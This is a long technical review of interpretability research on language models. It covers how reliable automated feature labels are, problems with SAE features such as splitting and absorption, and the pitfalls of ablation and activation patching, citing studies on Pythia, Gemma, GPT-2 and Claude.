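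A component can get a low score because its label is poor, even if the component is not hard to describe. For 1,000 features from an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, Puri and colleagues compared their own labels with those on Neuronpedia, a public website. With the new labels, average clarity rose from 0.43 to 0.57 and purity from 0.60 to 0.69. The features were the same, so the improvement came from the labels. Some improvement was expected, however, because the team had used FADE to refine its prompts.

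The language model doing the rating is another source of error. The cheaper GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o 79% of the time when GPT-4o judged a concept to be clearly present in a text, and 45% of the time when GPT-4o judged it partly present. FADE leaves out the partly present cases for reasons like this, but the clear cases also depend on the rater.

### Similar scores for trained and random networks

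If scores reflect what a network has learned, they should be much lower for a network that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The team trained SAEs on the normal models and on versions with random weights. Some random versions were the models before training. In others, the team replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size.

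This experiment trained SAEs normally on random language models, whereas Korznikov and colleagues kept parts of the SAE random and applied it to a trained model.

Heap and colleagues labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of each token's usual vector, so that the same token had a different vector every time, and the scores fell close to chance. The scores can therefore separate features that have a describable pattern from those that don't, but they don't show whether training produced the pattern.

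The labels for the random networks may still be accurate. A random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to that word, and "the word 'Tuesday'" could correctly describe such a feature. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over tokens. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts.

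The overlap did not appear in every model. In the smallest Pythia model, random versions scored clearly lower than the trained one, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model. Because the result varies by model, researchers need to run the random baseline on the model they are studying.

### Do repeated measurements agree?

Studies using these scores have also reached conflicting conclusions. Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs with more features scored higher, while Puri and colleagues found the reverse when they compared SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. The two studies used different SAEs and different scores, so each result could be right for its own setting. But van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that choices in the pipeline may affect scores more than the SAEs do.

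They studied SAEs on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with roughly 250 features in most experiments. They varied one thing at a time:

- the corpus, using general web text from two collections (the Pile and C4), Wikipedia or computer code;
- the draw, meaning which ten texts they picked at random from a feature's 100 top-activating ones;
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini;
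- the wording of the label, using three paraphrases with the same meaning.

Their main measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

If the variance between features is 0.04 and the variance in the same feature's score across conditions is 0.01, the ICC is 0.04/0.05, or 0.8. If the two variances are swapped, it is 0.2. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good. An estimate can be slightly negative when scores for the same feature differ more than scores for different features.

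| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

(ICC for Pythia-160M / Apertus-8B, from van der Ben and colleagues.)

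Detection was the most stable score overall, though fuzzing was more stable when only the draw changed. Rewording the label had little effect on simulation and detection scores but did change fuzzing scores, which is a serious weakness in a measure of whether a label's meaning is right. Changing the corpus or the draw gave an ICC below 0.5 for every score.

A low ICC for the corpus is not necessarily a fault, because a component can respond to different things in different kinds of text, as the BERT neurons did. One Pythia feature had a label about bacteria and infections on the Pile and one about computer viruses on code, and both may be part of a broader concept. But the ten features with the highest simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the top ten on C4 no more than two random lists would. Specialised features are unlikely to explain this, because both collections are general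 web text.

The draw could change a score greatly, although it should have no effect. For feature 2208 in Pythia, all five draws led to nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and mathematical expressions. The simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, so a researcher who ran only one draw might have called the label excellent or worthless. The detection score was 0.65 every time. The variation therefore came from the texts used for scoring, and comparing the wording of the labels would not have revealed it.

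The ICC for draws is harder to interpret because some draws were probably harder than others for all features. With about 240 features, the average simulation score should vary by only about 0.02 from one random draw to another, but it ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 on Pythia and from −0.13 to 0.46 on Apertus. The five draws also came in the same order from lowest to highest on both models, and chance is unlikely to produce the same pattern twice. The version of the ICC used for draws treats such a shared shift as disagreement about each feature. A shared shift would not change the ranking of features, but the ranking was unstable too, since the top-ten lists for simulation overlapped no more than expected by chance from draw to draw.

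Detection has a different problem. Each score came from 20 yes-or-no answers, so one changed answer moves it by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation of scores across features in the draw experiment. Even a few changed answers therefore produce a low ICC. Detection might be considerably more reliable if each label were scored on more texts.

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs. For every score and both models, the pipeline choices together accounted for more variance than the SAE design, which never accounted for more than 15%. For simulation on Pythia, the draw alone accounted for at least half (the paper gives both 50% and 59%). These percentages are approximate because the team did not test every combination of choices. They also used a single scoring model and studied one layer of each language model. Still, a small difference between two SAE designs, measured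 with one corpus and one draw, could easily come from the pipeline.

Labels could be highly reliable and still be wrong. The label for feature 63,699 in Apertus was about headings and titles on the Pile, physical properties on C4, attributed statements on Wikipedia, and assembly code on the code corpus. These four labels have almost nothing in common, but their simulation scores were all between 0.68 and 0.82, so someone who saw only the scores would think the feature was stable and well understood. Van der Ben and colleagues stress that they studied reliability, not validity (whether the scores measure what they are supposed to measure).

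### What the scores are useful for

The scores are more informative about large groups than about single components. Paulo and colleagues found that SAE features scored much higher than neurons, even when they counted only the most active neurons on each token. Averaging over hundreds of features can reveal a large difference like this even when each score is noisy, as long as researchers use the same pipeline for both groups. Heap and colleagues' noise control also scored far below the other networks. The scores are weaker evidence for small differences, such as those between SAE designs, and for which ten features are best.

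Labels can also suggest hypotheses to test more closely. Huang and colleagues accept this use of GPT-4's labels but warn against basing decisions on them. A label with a precision of 0.64 is a good start for this purpose, since the alternative is often no description at all. The neuron labelled "days of the week" responds to at least one day, and testing it on a few sentences about the other days would show how to narrow the label. Some later systems automate this process by proposing counterexamples and revising the label.

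A feature with a low-scoring label can still be interesting. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma-2-9B that makes the model write words about reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, because the texts that activate it have no simple description. They therefore also scored features by how well a label predicts the effect of an intervention. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than high-scoring ones, so a search that discards low-scoring labels would miss some of the features with the clearest effects.

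Researchers can address several of these weaknesses while keeping the method. Scoring labels for a random network shows how high the scores go without any learning, and testing labels on texts written to fit them exposes those that are too broad. To check reliability, van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5, or if the lists of top features overlap less than twice as much as chance would predict. None of the four scores in their own data reached an ICC of 0.5 across draws.

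Averaging scores over several draws can make them more reliable. If one draw has an ICC of r and the errors are independent, the average of k draws has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). On Pythia, averaging five draws would raise the reliability of detection from 0.18 to 0.52 and that of fuzzing from 0.35 to 0.73. It would not help simulation or purity, whose ICCs were about zero, because their scores contain no lasting differences between features for averaging to reveal.

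## Do features that look clean stay clean under closer study?

For some SAE features, closer study supported the first label. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features and examined a few in detail, including one labelled as responding to Arabic script. The label fitted the feature's strong activations better than its weak ones. Across 40 million tokens, the feature's activation correlated at 0.74 with a score for how likely each token was to be Arabic script. When the team removed the feature's contribution, the model predicted Arabic characters less well, both where the feature was strongly active and where it was about half as active. No single neuron was equivalent to the feature, and the neuron that tracked it most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

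Templeton and colleagues ran similar checks on four Claude 3 Sonnet features, which they labelled the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rated how well each label fitted about 1,000 of that feature's activations, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The labels fitted the strong activations well.

The labels fit less well at weaker activations. The bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature on instructions about which holes to use when assembling mechanical parts. Templeton and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. A weak activation might represent low confidence or a loosely related idea, in which case the label is right. The SAE might have separated the features imperfectly, or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low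 activation. The ratings can't show which of these reasons apply. However, setting weak activations to zero can improve the fit without making the reconstruction much worse, which supports the team's view that they matter little.

It was harder to test whether a feature responds to all the text that fits its label, because the team had no unbiased way to generate such text. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. The bridge feature was, on average, the most active feature in every language. Raising the feature's activation to ten times its maximum made the model describe itself as the bridge.

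A more abstract label also held up. One feature was active on the names of functions that add numbers in computer code. It was active on a function called "bar" when "bar" added its inputs, but not when "bar" multiplied them. It was also active when "bar" only called another function that did addition. When the team forced the feature on while the model processed code that multiplies 1 by 2, the model output 3 and an explanation that the function returns a sum.

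These results show that some labels hold up under close study, but not how many. Templeton and colleagues chose the first four features because they were easy to interpret, and Bricken and colleagues chose theirs because simple rules can identify the text that fits the label. The Arabic feature also failed to activate on five examples of the prefix "al-" ("the"), and another Arabic-script feature was active in exactly those places.

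### Splitting

A larger dictionary often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature, a pattern called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their SAE with 1 million features, two in the one with 4 million, and eleven in the one with 34 million. Bricken and colleagues saw a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into one for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text.

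Splitting undermines the claim that "San Francisco" is one of the model's basic units. It doesn't make the first label wrong, because the San Francisco feature in the small SAE still responds to San Francisco, and the eleven narrower features are separate components in another dictionary.

Dictionary size has a more direct effect on negative verdicts, such as "the model has no feature for this". Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in text. The chance of having one passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one in N, where N is the number of features that are ever active. The largest SAE had about 12 million of these, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would probably not get its own feature. Its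 absence from the dictionary would be weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because the model could still do so through a combination of broader features.

### Absorption

When a feature is affected by absorption, its label looks right but is wrong for particular inputs. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features that seemed to detect a word's first letter, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. In one of these SAEs, feature 6510 was active on most tokens that start with S and detected them with an F1 score of 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", where feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, was active instead.

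This happens because training penalizes an SAE for using many features. Suppose the model represents "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. An SAE with a feature for each direction needs both features, each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. If the "short" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the same vector exactly by itself, with an activation of √2 (about 1.41). The "starts with S" feature then has to be off, since otherwise the reconstruction would contain too much of its direction. This lowers the penalty whether it depends on the total activation or on the number of active features, and nothing changes for other words that start with S.

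Chanin and colleagues confirmed this using artificial data with known true features. When four features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. They then changed the data so that one feature, present in 5% of inputs, occurred only together with another, present in 25%. The SAE's version of the common feature was off whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed 5 of every 25 cases. A label naming the common feature would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.8. (Chanin and colleagues call this low recall, because they treat the SAE's feature as a classifier of inputs.) As with other labels that are too broad, reading top-activating examples would not reveal the problem.

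To check that feature 1085 carries first-letter information, the researchers had Gemma-2-2B complete prompts such as "dog has the first letter:". They also trained a linear classifier to find the direction that best separates tokens starting with S from other tokens. Feature 1085's alignment with this direction was only about a fifth of feature 6510's. But its activation on "short" was about five times 6510's usual activation, so it contributed about as much along the direction. Turning off feature 1085 greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. When the researchers first removed the part of the feature that lies along the "starts with S" direction, turning off the rest had no significant effect.

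Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and their own SAEs for small Qwen and Llama models. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. When more features were allowed to be active, the first-letter features missed fewer words but were also active on more of the wrong ones. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test counts a case only if the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates. The experiments cover only first letters, where every word belongs to exactly one broad category, so they don't show how often absorption affects features for topics such as deception. Chanin and colleagues do raise this as a concern for anyone who wants to use a feature as a detector.

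The gap in the Arabic feature looks similar, since a second feature activates instead on a particular prefix. Bricken and colleagues reported that other features often explain such gaps, but they did not test whether sparsity was the cause.

### Decomposition

A feature can have an accurate label and still combine simpler features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of data with three colours and three shapes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with six features can represent a blue square with two active features, "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine features can have one for every combination, so it needs only one active feature for the same input. Because training favours fewer active features, a larger SAE may learn "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square".

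To look for such mixtures, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. It rewrote each of 49,152 feature directions from GPT-2 small as a sum of about four parts from a dictionary of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts about scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Absorption would predict the last of these. The Android feature broke down into parts about mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

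A language model could usually identify a feature from the labels of its parts. It chose the right feature from five options 73% of the time on 1,000 random features, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so many of the breakdowns are incomplete.

The label "Einstein" still describes when the feature is active. The test examined the feature's direction, and its result undermines the assumption that the feature is indivisible. Someone who amplifies the Einstein feature may therefore also be adding a little "German" and a little "astronomy".

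Larger SAEs recombine what smaller ones contain, but they also add new information. Leask and colleagues took features from a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features and added them, one at a time, to an SAE with 768. A feature that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE had missed, while one that made it worse mostly duplicated something already there. A feature for the phrase "make sure" had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE, whose reconstruction error rose from 2.70 to 3.29 on text where that feature was active. The larger SAE's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. By the researchers' measure, 657 of the 1,536 features had no close counterpart. They conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

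### Different features from the same data

Even with the same dictionary size and data, an SAE's features depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in these weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. A pair counted as shared if the two features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both in the inputs they respond to and in the direction they add to the reconstruction.

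SAEs with 32,768 features on the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, while SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 in a detection test, well above the average of 0.72. Its closest available match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Even a correctly labeled feature could therefore be missing from a new SAE trained on the same data. On average, features that appeared in more of the nine SAEs had higher-scoring labels.

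The overlap depends heavily on the set-up. Longer training increased it and larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs that penalise total activation, as Anthropic's did, were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with the activation penalty had found more than 90% of features in common.

The amount of training data also affects how reproducible features are. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was often nearly as good with far less data. But in one SAE design for Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens had a strict match in the reference SAE, rising to 29% at 50 million. Scores for automatically written labels did not consistently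 improve with more data. A researcher who checked only reconstruction and label scores could therefore stop training long before the features became reproducible.

The meaning of the missing matches is less clear. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, and that they lie in small groups of directions that recur between runs. On this account, two SAEs can capture the same information but divide it into different features, just as two grids with different axes can each locate every point on a map. That would make the disagreement less worrying for someone studying what information the model contains, but it gives no reason to prefer one run's features over another's.

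### Word forms and word senses

"Bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river, and a feature that seems to represent one of these meanings may be responding to the word itself. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, used sentences in which human annotators had marked each word's sense, and selected 407 words with at least two clearly different senses. They called a feature sense-blind if its activations for the two senses differed by less than half a standard deviation.

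In GPT-2, between 18% and 32% of the active features in each layer were sense-blind. An SAE with four times as many features gave nearly the same figures. In the larger Pythia-410M, the range was 19% to 36%.

These figures don't measure how often labels are wrong. A feature for plural nouns should respond to "banks" whether the word refers to lenders or rivers, and "the word 'bank'" would be an accurate label for a feature that responds to both senses. Ait Hou and Hwa describe such features as monosemantic for a word form rather than a concept. The label is wrong only when it names just one sense, which is an easy mistake to make if all the top-activating examples come from financial news.

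Feature 5132 in one GPT-2 SAE is a clearer failure. Its automatically written label on Neuronpedia is "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", but it was active on 47.5% of all inputs and responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church", "dance" and "cell". The label may describe the feature's strongest activations, but it cannot describe nearly half of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the feature encodes word forms. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence against the label, because a feature active on so much text could respond about equally to both senses of many words without tracking any of those words.

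### The features that carry the most activation

Most evaluations give every feature equal weight, although a few features do much of the work of reconstruction. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation:

dominance of feature i = |fᵢ| / (|f₁| + |f₂| + … )

If three features are active at 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A feature's mean dominance is its average dominance over many inputs.

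Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME) divides an SAE's features into four equal groups by mean dominance and tests a sample from each. One language model writes a label for a feature. Another reads the label and three texts that activate the feature weakly, moderately and strongly, and ranks them from weakest to strongest. The score is the share of questions in which all three texts are ranked correctly. Random guessing would score about 17%.

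Including texts at three activation levels lets the test catch errors that a yes-or-no question would miss. Zhang and Wang built 80 artificial features and gave each a correct label and one that swapped the medium and high activations. DAME ranked the correct label higher for all 80 features. Scores based only on whether the feature was active did so for at most 22.

Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8%, against 64.1% for the rest, or about two more mistakes per hundred questions. A gap this small is almost no help in judging any single feature. It appeared in 65.2% of the SAEs. It was largest in BatchTopK and TopK SAEs, at 5.9 and 5.1 percentage points, and only 1.1 points in the standard design. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed a slight difference in the opposite direction, but it was not statistically significant.

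A low score could also mean that a feature is hard to describe, not that it mixes several concepts. Zhang and Wang addressed some alternative explanations. The gap remained when they asked for longer labels, compared features that were active equally often, and changed the models that wrote and judged the labels. They also trained 210 SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, so no language model was needed as a judge. Dominant features were again less likely to be active within a single concept.

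The gap may still matter because it affects features that account for a disproportionate share of the activation. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features accounted for 7.8% of the activation on an input. In a dictionary of 16,000 features, that would be about 125 times an equal share. When researchers trace which features led to an answer, they tend to look at the largest contributions. An average over all features therefore slightly overstates how well the labels fit the features an explanation is likely to use.

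Dominant features were also more likely to be near-duplicates. In the median SAE, they had 1.64 times as many close matches in direction as the average active feature. In one SAE on Pythia-160M, a feature that responds to "the" was active 316 times and another that responds to possessives such as "whose" was active 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Their labels would be quite different, but their directions were similar, and adding either one to the model's activations raised its preference for the same next word by a similar amount. Zhang and Wang call this sharding. The two labels describe when the SAE uses a direction better than they describe what the direction does.

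### Finer description or error?

A possible reply to many of these results is that no single level of detail is right. "San Francisco" and "the Presidio" can both be correct, at different levels of detail. Chanin and colleagues accept this for a feature that splits into one for capital L and one for lower-case l, since either the single feature or the split pair may be more useful for a given purpose.

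One test of the reply is to keep the component fixed and check whether its old label makes a false prediction. After ordinary splitting, the label still holds because the broad feature responds to everything it did before. The Einstein feature's label also holds, as long as nobody claims that the feature is indivisible. Under absorption, the label fails, because "starts with S" predicts that feature 6510 will be active on "short", and it is not. A longer label that lists every exception would be accurate, but it would no longer describe a natural category, because the exceptions depend on which other features the SAE learned. The label "intensifying adjectives" also fails for feature 5132, since no level of detail makes it fit nearly half of all inputs.

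Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, challenge the reply by arguing that there may be a right list of features. They assume that a model builds each representation by adding a few directions, which they call atoms, from a fixed list. Under further conditions, they prove that an SAE with a suitable limit on active features recovers the most common atoms in its data, and that larger SAEs recover more atoms.

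They attribute splitting and absorption to the SAE having too few features. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with one feature available for them learns a general pet feature. With two, it does best by learning "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and the general feature disappears. With three, it can learn all the atoms, and the general feature returns.

Peng and colleagues observed this in SAEs trained on the outputs of an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. For three dictionary sizes, they picked out the feature that best matched "starts with a" and measured how often it was active on inputs with particular opening letters:

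| Features in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, narrower features had taken over most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" inputs. This loss disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features per input as the largest ones, which suggests the main cause was too tight a limit on active features.

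The features were also more stable than the work on random starting values would suggest. In SAEs with 4,096 features, about 70% of the feature directions had a close match in each of five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data. These percentages are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Paulo and Belrose required matching features to respond to similar inputs as well as have similar directions.

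If the theory is right, some label changes correct mistakes rather than just add detail. One feature in a 4,096-feature SAE responded to the word "transform", to electrical transformers and to the robots in the Transformers films. The largest SAE had a separate feature for each. Labeling the first feature "transformation" would have been wrong, not just imprecise, and the unrelated things it combined could be seen clearly only with the larger SAE.

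The theory does not yet settle how to treat features inside language models. Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models and suggest studying internal activations next. They also used the features of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, without showing that the same features would appear in an even larger one. Chanin and colleagues found that absorption increased when they went from about 16,000 to 65,000 features in Gemma-2-2B, and they doubt that adjusting size or sparsity will remove it. Both results could be right if the Gemma SAEs were still too small or allowed too few active features, but nobody has shown the lost first-letter features returning in that model.

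## Do interventions settle what a component does?

A component can respond to information that the model never uses, so after reading examples, researchers usually intervene. They do this in three main ways:

- **Ablation** removes the component's contribution. Researchers replace its activation with zero, an average, or its value on an unrelated prompt, and measure how much less the model favours its original answer.
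- **Activation patching** copies an activation between prompts. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", store the component's activation, and insert it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.
- **Steering** sets the activation to a chosen value, often an unusually high one, while the model writes freely. Researchers then look for changes in the text.

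A change in output shows that the intervention had an effect. But a verdict about a component is usually about the model as it normally runs, and the intervention may have put the model in a state it never normally reaches.

### A patch that works through an unused route

To find a single variable inside a component, researchers can patch along one direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives:

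new activation = activation on B + (p_A − p_B)v

Here p_A and p_B measure how far the two activations lie along v. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how such a patch can succeed for the wrong reason.

Suppose a component has two activations, (h₁, h₂), with values (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. Although h₁ distinguishes the prompts, it is causally disconnected. Later layers don't use it, so patching along h₁ alone has no effect. Changing h₂ would affect later layers, but h₂ is dormant, meaning that it stays at 0 on all normal prompts. Patching along h₂ alone therefore has no effect either, since its value is the same on both prompts.

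We can now patch along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The two activations lie at 1/√2 and −1/√2 along it, a difference of √2, so the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to prompt B's activation, giving (0, 1). This activates the dormant h₂, so the output can change. The patch has used information about the prompts from h₁ to affect the output through h₂, a connection the model never normally makes. Copying the whole activation from A would have left h₂ at 0 and the output unchanged.

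Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using the task that Moghadasi and Ghaderi later used. The model has to name the recipient, so the correct answer after "Mary and John went out, and John gave the milk to" is "Mary". Earlier work had traced how attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and had found that the neurons in layer 8 contribute little. Makelov and colleagues still searched those neurons with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction step by step until patching along it has the desired effect on the output.

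DAS found a direction that reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average. When the team removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching all the neurons in the layer slightly increased the preference for the correct name. DAS even found an effective direction after the team replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, so its success is weak evidence of what the layer learned.

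The same method also found a direction that the model does seem to use. It lies in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds its output to and later layers read from. Patching along this direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the preference reversed on average. The reduction was still 127.5% after the team removed the part of the direction that the main name-copying heads ignore. Patching the whole residual stream at that position reduced the preference by 123.6%. The direction was also closely aligned with the one that most affects where those heads attend.

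### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for an illusion can reject a correct explanation. They use a toy network from the original paper that turns an input x into hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The output always equals the input, and h₃ appears to carry the signal. Patching h₃ from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected.

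The direction for h₃ is (0, 0, 1), the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with the second part alone raises the output only to 1.8, or 20% of the full change. By this test, the direction that seemed correct is an illusion.

That calculation keeps the second part at its shorter length. If that part is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output is 5, so h₃ passes, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss larger. The supposedly illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also passes, because the part of it that affects the output lies along the same line. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, although it may work better in GPT-2, where a layer's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

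Wu and colleagues also dispute the experimental evidence. The patch that reduced GPT-2's preference by 46.7% changed its answer only 4.2% of the time, and they regard this result as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the reduction matters because several components often carry the same signal, and three with this effect would be enough to change the answer.

In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may simply produce the answer it was trained to produce. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where the test sentences used new names and templates.

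The two teams agree on much of what happens in GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching in the residual stream changed the answer about 70% of the time, compared with 4% in the layer-8 neurons. They too conclude that those neurons carry hardly any information about the names' positions.

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret a patch that relies on a disconnected part. Wu and colleagues attribute it to how the network distributes information over many neurons, and reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues accept that a layer could contain two real signals that normally cancel out, with the patch changing only one. They consider this unlikely because their argument implies that an effective direction will exist in every layer that lies between two communicating components, whatever the layer's weights. The result with random weights supports this prediction.

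### How common are misleading patches?

Interventions often produce activations that the model would not normally have. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give the example of activations that fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Copying the first coordinate from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. They also found such shifts in real models with several common methods.

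Such a shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can mislead if it activates a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. If a patch activates a hidden pathway, it is still true that the patch changes the answer, but the model might not normally compute its answer this way.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so they did not change the models' normal answers. By switching the pathways off after an intervention, the researchers could tell which of its successes depended on them.

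In one task, the model had to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". When Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with the more easily detected kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on that pathway. In GPT-2 small, a penalty for unusual activity in later layers reduced the share from nearly all to under 5%. Checking whether the patched activation itself looked normal did not help. On the pronoun task, patched activations tended to be closer to normal in successes that depended on a planted pathway than in genuine successes.

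This experiment shows that DAS will use a hidden pathway if one is available, but not how often models have such pathways. To look for them in unmodified models, Liu and Chen repeated interventions while keeping each later neuron within its normal range for the answer given. They counted a success as suspicious if this restriction removed more than the model's typical preference for an answer. For standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model and task.

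The main exception came when DAS was prevented from using the most obvious directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on a task about singular and plural verbs were then suspicious, compared with none of 2,232 successes from the same kind of search in Pythia-6.9B.

The low rates are reassuring about standard patches in the residual stream, where these experiments took place. They are weaker evidence against the kind of illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, which arose among the neurons inside a layer and affected the answer through attention heads. Liu and Chen's check does not cover pathways through attention. It also detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which each neuron's activation was within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

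### Why a small ablation effect can mislead

Ablation can also produce the opposite error, making an important component look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". It measured each layer's importance by its direct effect and its total effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score falls when the layer is ablated, including the effect of any resulting changes in later layers.

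For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation also deprives later layers of information. After the team ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more than usual. Some late layers of neurons, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, lowered it less after the ablation.

In the middle layers, these two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer normally adds 10 points, ablating it would therefore lower the final score by only about 3. A researcher who ranked layers by total effect could place this one below a layer that adds 4 points and has no backup.

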